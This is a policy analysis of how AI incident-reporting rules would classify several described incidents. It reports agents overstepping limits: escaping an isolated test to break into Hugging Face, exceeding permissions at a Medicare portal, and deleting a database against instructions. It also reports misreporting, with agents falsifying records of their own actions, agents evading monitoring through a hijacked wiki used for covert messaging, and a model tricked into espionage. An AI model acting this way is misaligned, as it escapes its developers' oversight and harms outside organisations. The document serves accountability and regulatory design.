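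**Replit under the EU Code.** Lemkin told the agent not to change anything and it did anyway, so he couldn't reliably direct it. That is enough to meet the Code's definition. But he could still switch the agent off, and Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include failures this small.

**Medicare under the EU Code.** An agent exceeded its permissions, and nobody at OpenAI knew for weeks. Nobody tried to redirect or stop it, so no command failed. Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on whether a company can still direct an agent it isn't watching. In practice it can't, but the Code's wording could support either reading.

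**Espionage under the Seoul commitments.** Anthropic's safety policy at the time had no formal threshold for hacking, and the ministers at Seoul had mentioned only weapons and the evasion of human oversight as examples of severe risk. Anthropic could therefore say that its model hadn't crossed any threshold. OpenAI's framework did have a cybersecurity threshold, which rates a model High if it automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. If the spies had used an OpenAI model for the same campaign, that model might well have crossed the threshold.

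**Espionage under the Apollo grades.** The espionage seems to count as a loss of control, even though the spies were in control throughout. Stix and colleagues accepted any scenario that fitted one of four definitions, including the Senate bill's. One of the bill's conditions is that a system deviates from rules its designers set, and Claude did so when the spies tricked it. The grade would then depend on the value of the stolen information, which no one seems to have estimated publicly.

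**Hugging Face under the Seoul commitments.** OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a model that, given a high-level goal, plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets. The agents had such a goal, to pass a test, and they worked out the attack themselves using previously unknown flaws. It is debatable whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether an attack by hundreds of agents shows what one model can do. OpenAI evidently didn't think the research model had reached Critical, since it later presented Astra as the first model to do so. The attack fits High more easily, but High requires safeguards only before deployment, and OpenAI was never going to deploy this model.

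### Did the agents deceive their developer?

The remaining arguable answer, on whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, has received the most careful legal analysis. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written within days of OpenAI's disclosure, sets aside three of the law's four kinds of incident because they require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth kind has three elements, all of which must be present.

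The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but the public didn't yet know whether they had hidden what they were doing. They may simply have used every means available.

A month later, Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. This makes the first element considerably easier to establish. OpenAI's lawyers could still point out that the agents whose reasoning mentioned tampering wanted to fool the automated grader, not the people at OpenAI. But the grader was OpenAI's, and a court might not care which part of the company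 an agent was trying to fool.

The second element is that the deception took place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably meets this element, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.

The third element, which they consider the hardest, is that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial harm, and Arnold and Llerena see it as quite remote from a disaster of the size the law describes. But one of the investigators, giving a personal opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot", and OpenAI cited it as one reason for pausing some of its training in August. If 700 agents can cooperate for days without their developer noticing, it doesn't seem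 far-fetched that a similar group could do a billion dollars of damage to a less fortunate target. That is a judgement about the future, though, and under SB 53 the developer makes it first.

Arnold and Llerena object to writing a reporting duty this way. A report is meant to start an investigation, but a company may need that investigation to find out whether its model was deceptive or has become more dangerous. They propose that companies report anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous capability or a security failure.

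Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law didn't apply and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, calls this a mistake. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to require monitoring for conduct by models in training or evaluation that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This wording would clearly cover the Hugging Face incident and probably the Medicare portal incident. It wouldn't cover the Replit agent or the spying campaign, because the models involved were already on sale.

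### A clear path that nobody knew they needed

The Hugging Face attack is the only incident that clearly meets the EU Code's definition of loss of control. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and offline. When it closed their first route to the internet in early July, they found another within days. This was a failure to reliably direct a model, which meets the Code's definition even though OpenAI could still shut the model down.

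The attack doesn't meet the Report's definition, because neither regaining control nor cleaning up afterwards came close to being extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI could have regained control at any time by ending the tests, which it did soon after investigating the alert of 19 July. Some of the cleanup took longer, and the company found and shut down one more version of the research model's family on 29 July.

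For 12 days, however, the people who could have taken that path didn't know they needed to. The Report's definition doesn't account for this. A rule that a national authority takes over once the developer has tried and failed to stop its system would have had the same problem, because the developer can't try until it notices something. The Medicare case is worse in this respect because the ignorance lasted for weeks.

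The Apollo grades also classify the attack on Hugging Face oddly. No public estimate puts the damage anywhere near $1.4 billion, so by cost the attack was a deviation, the same grade as the incident with Lemkin's database and the agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31. The grades were meant to help officials decide which events deserve attention, but officials who followed them here would have left the attack to the company.

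### Both a cyberattack and a loss of control

Hugging Face treated the incident as a cyberattack. The company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it disclosed it publicly on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It could tell that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, but not whose agent it was or whether a person had sent it. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

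A victim will usually be in this position, because an escaped test agent and an agent working for a spy may leave much the same traces on a server. The developer has the opposite problem. On 27 June OpenAI's staff could see agents misbehaving in a test, which is fairly ordinary, and they had no reason to suspect a crime against another company. Identifying the event required evidence from both companies, which they combined on 20 July when they found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

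The definitions treat the overlap between loss of control and cyberattacks differently. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence as separate systemic risks, but one event can be both, and a provider has to assess both risks anyway. The International AI Safety Report puts cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Under that split, the Hugging Face attack has to count as a malfunction, because nobody intended it, while the espionage campaign is malicious use. A government that divided its work this way would send two similar break-ins to different offices, and for the first few days it might not know which office should handle which.

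The voluntary American practices of October 2026 have the same weakness. The Hugging Face attack would count as a "control incident" under them, since neither an operator nor an adversary directed it. The espionage campaign would count as an ordinary attack. This distinction is very clear once an investigation is finished, but Hugging Face couldn't have used it on 16 July.

The overlap helped with reporting in the EU. The Code sets no deadline for reporting a loss of control as such, but it gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the five days started when OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, they ended on 25 July. Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public on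 21 July, so its report would have met the deadline.

In another case, which involved no breach, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has shown any measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines obviously applies. OpenAI filed a report anyway. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, and neither side has explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil.

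### Who acted after the Hugging Face attack

The companies acted weeks before public bodies did, and each relied on control over its own computers rather than on any definition of AI risk.

| Who | What they did | On what basis | Time after the attack ended on 13 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack, having told law enforcement | Its own systems and ordinary criminal law | 3 days |
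| OpenAI | Began containment | Its own models | 7 days |
| METR and Redwood Research | Published an investigation | An agreement with OpenAI | About 6 weeks |
| EU AI Office | Sent formal requests for information to leading developers | Article 91 of the AI Act | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Senator Josh Hawley | Opened an inquiry into OpenAI | Congress's power to investigate | About 8 weeks |

Wijk and colleagues, the outside evaluators, had no legal right to be there. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. They write that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They didn't examine how OpenAI had responded to the incident or check the claims in OpenAI's own report, so there is still no independent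 public account of why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.

The AI Office could rely on Article 55's duty to report serious incidents, but it isn't certain that the duty applied. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This conclusion is easier to defend because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act doesn't cover a model it had never put on the market. The Commission doesn't treat a serious incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

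The Commission couldn't yet enforce these rules when the companies briefed it in July. The requests later that month rested on Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the documents it needs to check a provider's compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq. Virkkunen told the Commission's scientific panel in October that one topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of, which bears directly on what went wrong in July, Constantin reports. The legal form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic isn't public, according to Hardwareluxx. Lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to update the Act to cover models still in testing, according to MLex (2026).

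Anthropic searched the records of more than 140,000 of its test runs, apparently because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found three in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx reports that a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet, and that the models got in through weak passwords or unprotected access points. No known law required the search, and it is a good argument for telling other developers about incidents quickly, whatever the official category.

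In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't need a definition of catastrophic risk to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. Hawley's inquiry was about the attack itself. A Senate inquiry can call witnesses and embarrass a company, but it can't order the company to change how it tests its models.

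### Australia after the Medicare breach

The least damaging of the OpenAI incidents has led to the most concrete plans for new law. Australia's parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August, before the government knew about the Medicare portal breach. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee in October. He said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, and that new monitoring would let staff stop training if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't.

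On 12 October the committee sent the prime minister its early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and making early access for security agencies a condition of training new models in Australia. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* adds that developers would have to track incidents and report them by set deadlines. As a parliamentary committee, it can only recommend these measures, and its final report was due at the end of November.

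The prime minister's department ran a separate government review with the national cyber security coordinator, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, which runs the portal. Six bodies examined one agent's visit to a statistics website, presumably because none of them was clearly responsible for the problem. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but didn't publish the findings behind them (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026).

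No public body appears to have refused any of these cases for lack of remit. The Australian Federal Police came closest, telling the parliamentary committee that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics reports that the agent had broken no current law. Hugging Face had reported a similar intrusion to law enforcement within days, so whether the police hear about such an event may depend on whether the victim reports it.

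The government plans a new AI regulator that could evaluate models and impose penalties, and it is considering an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Companies that report on time would get some protection from penalties. Computertrends notes that disclosure remains voluntary until there is a law.

The recommendation on reporting handles the overlap better than the American laws do. It calls for the government to consider mandatory, time-bound reports covering both "misaligned behaviour" and "agentic cyber incidents", so a company could report an incident without first deciding which of the two it was. In November the government still hadn't announced the reporting deadline, and it didn't expect parliament to pass the legislation before 2027.

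## How aviation, public health and nuclear safeguards define what triggers a duty

Six bodies in Australia looked into the Medicare breach. If a foreign airliner had crashed near Canberra, a treaty dating from the 1940s would have determined which country investigated. Aviation, public health and nuclear safeguards all have definitions that oblige a particular institution to act, and people in these fields have had decades to find where those definitions fail.

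### What counts as an aircraft accident

The 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation requires the country where a foreign aircraft crashes to open an inquiry if the crash involves death, serious injury or a serious technical defect. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, explains this duty in *Accident Investigation* and sets out the detailed rules in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024).

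For an ordinary crewed aircraft, an accident has to happen between the time someone boards to fly and the time everyone has got off. At least one of three things must also be true:

- Someone dies or is badly hurt from being in the aircraft, touching part of it or standing in its jet blast.
- The aircraft suffers damage that affects its strength, performance or handling and would normally need a major repair.
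- The aircraft is missing, or nobody can get to it.

The annex defines most of these terms further. A serious injury includes one that needs more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within a week of the injury, and most broken bones, but not a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose. A doctor who knows nothing about aviation can apply this definition. ICAO also rules on borderline cases of damage. An engine falling off is an accident even if only the engine is damaged, while an emergency evacuation doesn't count unless somebody is seriously hurt or the aircraft is significantly damaged. ICAO warns against using repair costs as the sole guide, because an old aircraft may not be worth repairing after fairly minor damage. The grades that Stix and colleagues proposed for loss of control rely on cost alone.

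In aviation, near misses have their own category, the serious incident, which differs from an accident "only in the result". To identify one, investigators consider whether the event could credibly have become an accident and how many defences were left, ignoring those that failed. If two airliners end up on the same runway and miss each other only because one pilot happens to look up, that is a serious incident. It would be an ordinary incident if an alarm, a controller and both crews could each still have prevented the collision. The country where a serious incident happens must investigate it if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg. Under California's AI law, by contrast, a developer must report a loss of control only if someone is hurt.

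Investigators also don't need to know whether anyone intended the harm. The definition excludes injuries that other people inflict, but not damage to the aircraft, so the shooting down of an airliner still counts as an accident. If investigators suspect a deliberate act, they must immediately alert the aviation security authorities.

### Five countries with a claim to one crash

The annex settles competing claims over an investigation by putting one country in charge and giving the other countries involved a right to take part. Suppose an Irish-registered aircraft, leased to a Kenyan airline, designed in France and assembled in Germany, crashes in Peru. Peru must open the investigation and is responsible for running it. The other four countries can each send a representative to visit the site, examine the wreckage, see the evidence and join the discussion of causes, under the control of Peru's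 chief investigator.

Peru can delegate all or part of the investigation to another country or a regional organisation, if both agree. If it hands over the whole investigation, the other country also writes the final report, but Peru keeps its obligation under the annex. Ukraine delegated an investigation to the Netherlands after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukrainian territory in July 2014. About two-thirds of the people on board were Dutch, and the Dutch Safety Board led the investigation.

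There are also default rules for cases where the obvious owner is missing or does nothing:

| Situation | Who investigates |
|---|---|
| The crash is in a country that has joined the convention | That country |
| That country neither investigates nor delegates | The country of registration can ask to take over, followed by those of the operator, designer and manufacturer. If it gets no reply within 30 days, it should go ahead |
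| The crash is in a country outside the convention that won't investigate | The country of registration should try to, followed by the others in the same order |
| The crash is at sea, or nobody can establish that it was in any country's territory | The country of registration must |

The rule about silence is only a recommendation, and it doesn't give the replacement investigator access to the wreckage. The more serious weakness is that the country leading the investigation may be to blame for the crash. Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board, and Iran led the investigation because the plane crashed on its territory. Canada, which had lost dozens of citizens, complained that the final report didn't explain why the Guards had fired.

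Under these rules, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare breach, and the United States, as the developer's home country, would have been entitled to send a representative. Most of the evidence was in OpenAI's records in California, but ICAO also requires every country to give the investigators any relevant information it has. The rules fit the Hugging Face attack less well, because hundreds of agents can attack servers in several countries at once, while an aircraft comes down in one place. An AI treaty could borrow the rule for crashes at sea and have the developer's home country lead the investigation by default.

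These Annex 13 rules concern investigation, and ICAO states that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents. Investigators can only recommend changes. The rules therefore establish who finds out what happened, but someone also needs to stop an AI agent that is still running.

### Four questions about an outbreak

Public health authorities have to act while an event is under way. The International Health Regulations of 1969 covered only three diseases, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. That list was precise, but it did not cover SARS, a new disease that spread between continents in 2003. The 2005 version covers any event that may become an international health emergency, whatever the cause. By December 2011 the United States had reported 24 events, half of them linked to influenza and one an oil spill, according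 to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*.

A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza must always go to the World Health Organization (WHO). For other events, officials work through the questions in Annex 2, given here in the 2005 wording of WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*:

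1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If any two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO. It has 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to send the notification. *Global Public Health Security* explains that the notification goes through a national focal point, an office that must be reachable at all times.

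The two-answer rule makes the instrument less fragile than its vague wording suggests. Counting each yes as 1 and each no as 0, the duty arises when

*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + *q*₄ ≥ 2.

Eleven of the 16 possible combinations meet this condition. An official who is sure that two answers are "yes" doesn't need to settle the others, even if her colleagues disagree about them. If a country has too little information to answer the questions, it should still keep WHO informed and consult it.

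The national official decides only whether the event *may* be an international emergency, and the Director-General of WHO decides whether it is one after consulting the country concerned. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General consults an expert committee before deciding. In July 2022 the committee split over mpox, with nine members against declaring an emergency and six in favour, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. A country can't block the process by staying silent, because WHO can follow up reports from other sources and ask the government to reply within 24 hours. If an event involves the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, WHO must pass the notification on immediately, so a government that reports a radiation leak to WHO loses no time by choosing the wrong agency.

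Even when the rules name who decides, the decision can be slow. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but WHO didn't declare an emergency until August. Governments can also ignore the Director-General's recommendations after a declaration, because they aren't binding. Since September 2025 the Director-General has also been able to declare a higher level of emergency, called a "pandemic emergency", but eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the amendments that created it.

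### How often officials agree

A trigger made of short questions should produce the same answer whoever applies it. *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of this commissioned by WHO. The researchers invited 193 national focal points to judge ten fictitious events, and 142 completed the survey. For each event, the officials answered the four questions and decided whether their country should notify WHO. Seven outside experts did the same exercise, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five of the experts gave it.

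The researchers measured agreement as the share of officials who chose the most common answer. The median across the ten events was 78%. For six events, which most officials wanted to report, agreement ranged from 76% to 91%. For the other four it was 54% to 60%, close to an even split.

Even 78% is less impressive than it sounds. If 78% of officials say yes and the rest say no, the chance that two officials picked at random agree is

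0.78² + 0.22² ≈ 0.66.

At 55%, the median for the four difficult events, the chance is about 0.505.

Officials agreed about obvious cases, such as that drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic was serious and that an accident causing blast and burn injuries wouldn't spread abroad. They disagreed about whether a moderate rise in dengue fever was serious and whether a local outbreak of untreatable bacteria was unusual. Haustein and colleagues conclude that only numerical thresholds would produce full agreement about the dengue case. They also found that 64% of the focal points broke the two-answer rule at least once, so some officials evidently trusted their own judgement over the form.

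The errors were mostly over-reports, which are safer than missed events. The typical focal point caught four of the five events that the experts would have reported, but also flagged two of the four that they wouldn't have.

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, found the same pattern in 175 real events. One investigator applied the four questions using only what people knew at the time, and three experts judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The questions flagged 44 of the 46 events that the experts judged to be of international concern, but also 80 of the other 129. The investigator's answers on travel and trade restrictions matched the experts' view in 96% of cases, but those on seriousness matched in only 50%. Seriousness is also the criterion on which the Seoul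 commitments, which use the word "severe", and several AI reporting duties most resemble Annex 2.

Edelstein and colleagues accept the false alarms because missing a pandemic would be much worse and because countries send few notifications. The number of notifications may not be so low for AI. If officials applied an equally cautious test to 10,000 harmless incidents involving AI agents, they would receive about 6,200 unnecessary reports.

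Both studies also leave out politics, because the outbreaks were hypothetical and reporting them could not reduce tourism. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit which found that focal points were not yet a major source of early information. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, which covered 121 focal points in late 2019, found that most knew how to notify WHO but struggled to get information or cooperation from other ministries. Even a designated office with trained staff and a good form will fail if nobody tells it what is happening.

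### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons aren't diverting material to make them. It uses a threshold called a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium the threshold is 8 kg, and inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. They allow three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, because extracting it takes time.

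The basic check is bookkeeping. Suppose a store starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg. It should contain

120 + 40 − 35 = 125 kg.

If inspectors find 116 kg, then 9 kg is missing, which is more than a significant quantity.

The weight of plutonium is much easier to verify than the capabilities of an AI model. Inspectors from rival countries can use the same scales and should get the same result. Plutonium can't be copied, and 4 kg remains 4 kg even if someone finds a better way to use it. An AI model can gain capabilities from better tools or hide them in a test, and thieves can copy its weights without removing the original. Training compute is also measurable, but it is much less closely tied to capability than plutonium is to a plutonium bomb.

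The 8 kg figure is more than the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained, which was about 6 kg of plutonium. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kg a year, so a 1% measurement error amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and unannounced visits.

The IAEA uses the figure of 8 kg of plutonium mainly to decide how closely and how often inspectors look. A loss of that size doesn't automatically oblige the agency to accuse anyone. Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council if the agency can't verify that no material has gone missing. North Korea had declared only about 90 grams of separated plutonium. After samples suggested that it had produced more, and it refused inspectors access to two sites, the board reported it in April 1993 without needing proof that it had 8 kg.

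A regulator could require a company to suspend a model when the company can't account for what the model's agents have been doing, without first proving that the model is dangerous. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts works similarly. This kind of trigger might be more useful for AI than a numerical threshold.

### The Security Council and an undefined threat

The UN Charter relies on the Security Council's judgment instead of a measurable threshold such as the kilograms used in nuclear safeguards. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace", a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and then recommends or orders a response, which can include sanctions or military force. The Charter defines none of these three terms. Some delegations in 1945 wanted to define aggression, but most feared that any list of aggressive acts would be incomplete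 and could push the Council into acting too early.

This has let the Council deal with cases the drafters could hardly have listed. In 1992 it found a threat to the peace in Libya's failure to renounce terrorism, and in September 2014 it found one in the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The Charter gives the decision to the Council alone, so legal arguments about whether a virus really threatens peace don't delay the Council.

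But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. Russia and China repeatedly blocked action on Syria from 2011. A permanent member is also very unlikely to let the Council find that the member itself is the threat.

The General Assembly created a partial fallback in 1950. If a veto stops the Security Council from acting, the Assembly can meet in emergency session within 24 hours and recommend a collective response. It did so in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion. The Assembly can't order sanctions, so the fallback is more likely to produce a statement than action.

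### Two routes to a clear owner

The four systems combine a trigger, a decider and a fallback in different proportions:

| | Trigger | Who decides | If that body doesn't act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft accidents | Observable injury, damage or disappearance | The country where it happened | Other countries can ask to take over, in a fixed order |
| Disease outbreaks | Two yes answers out of four | The country, then the Director-General | WHO can follow up other sources if the country is silent |
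| Nuclear safeguards | The IAEA can't verify that no material is missing | The IAEA's board | The Security Council can still act by itself |
| Threats to the peace | Undefined | The Security Council | The General Assembly can make recommendations |

A trigger can make ownership clear if it is so precise that nobody can reasonably dispute whether it has been met. This works best for things that can be weighed or counted. But a precise trigger can go out of date. ICAO has amended Annex 13 nineteen times since 1951, and the duties to notify and investigate serious incidents date only from 1994. A precise trigger can also miss events its drafters didn't foresee, as the 1969 health regulations missed SARS, and it gives people a reason to stay just below the threshold.

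A precise definition of an event can also still leave unclear who is responsible for it. However precisely ICAO defined an accident, several countries could still dispute who should investigate. A separate rule assigns the investigation based on where the aircraft came down. Most of the AI definitions cover only whether an event counts and have no equivalent of this second rule.

The other route is to name a decider and add a default rule for overlaps, which allows a trigger as vague as "threat to the peace". This approach is close to what Kaplow calls a standard, and it suits new dangers better. It fails when the decider is slow, biased or deadlocked, so the fallback matters as much as the choice of decider. The fallback also needs a deadline that fits the danger, since thirty days is reasonable for aircraft wreckage but far too long for an AI agent copying itself between servers.

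### An illustration: loss of control in four questions

The following invented test shows what a definition of loss of control modelled on Annex 2 might look like. If at least two answers are yes, the developer must notify a named national office within 24 hours of learning the facts.

| Question | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Did the AI system act outside the limits its operator had set? | Yes. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in an isolated test |
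| Did it enter computers or accounts without the owner's permission? | Yes |
| Did it run for over a day before its operator noticed, or keep running after the operator tried to stop it? | Yes. OpenAI discovered the attack a week after it ended |
| Could it have caused serious harm if it had continued? | Disputed |

OpenAI would have had to notify the office by 21 July, the day after it identified its agents as the attackers. It could not have avoided this by arguing about serious harm, because the other three answers were enough to trigger the duty. The question about noticing also covers a case that the International AI Safety Report's definition misses, where a company could stop its agents but doesn't know it needs to.

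People would disagree, for good reasons, about whether the incident counted as serious harm. OpenAI could point out that the agents were trying to find out how a test was graded and hurt nobody. A regulator could answer that agents with administrator-level access to parts of a company's infrastructure could have done great damage, whatever their goal.

ICAO's test for near misses would narrow this dispute. OpenAI's isolation and monitoring had failed, so investigators would ignore them. Hugging Face's own defences eventually worked, but the attack was already fading as agents' test runs ended. The two sides would have to decide whether the end of the runs was a safeguard or luck. This would still be a judgement, but about a particular fact, and outside experts could examine the logs and give an opinion.

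The argument would matter more if the same test also decided when a public body should take over from the developer. A government would probably want to require a finding of serious harm before using such a drastic power, so who was in charge would depend on the answer to the most disputed question.

Notification also has a timing problem. On 16 July Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it, so it could have answered only one of the test's questions with confidence. The test would therefore need something like the consultation rule in the health regulations, so that victims could report when they could answer yes to only one question. The office might then have asked every large developer to check its logs four days before OpenAI made the connection.

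The test would also catch trivial events. If an AI office assistant opened a colleague's private folder on a Friday evening, against instructions, and nobody noticed until Monday, the test would give three yes answers. A legislature could limit the duty to the most capable models or to break-ins at other organisations, though people would then argue about where each limit lies.

### One owner or several

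A serious argument against making a single agency responsible is that it can be incompetent, short of staff or too close to the companies it supervises. If several agencies watch the same risk, one may catch what another misses. Iran's investigation of an airliner that its own forces had shot down shows the danger of relying on one body that has a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

Simple arithmetic supports this, if the agencies work independently. Suppose each of three agencies would miss a dangerous incident 20% of the time. The chance that all three miss it is

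0.2³ = 0.008,

or less than 1%. But agencies that know about each other may not work independently. If each one checks less carefully because it expects the other two to do the job, and so misses 60% of incidents, the chance that all three miss one is

0.6³ = 0.216.

That is slightly worse than a single agency that misses 20%. The agencies may also miss the same things, for example because they all depend on the same company's reports.

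Three agencies can all detect an incident and each wait for another to respond, so overlap protects the public only if someone must act when the others do not. Aviation assigns this duty even when several bodies are involved. Five countries can examine the same wreckage and challenge each other's conclusions, but one of them must lead, and a set order determines which of the others can ask to replace it first.

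A similar rule for AI could need only require the first office that receives a report to keep the case until another office accepts it in writing. Britain's fallback to the Cabinet Office already works much like this. In the United States, four offices receive reports under the California, New York and Illinois laws, and the first to hear from the company would be in charge from that moment. It might be the wrong office, but it would have a strong incentive to find the right one quickly. The rule would still achieve little in an emergency unless lawmakers also gave that office the power to order a shutdown.
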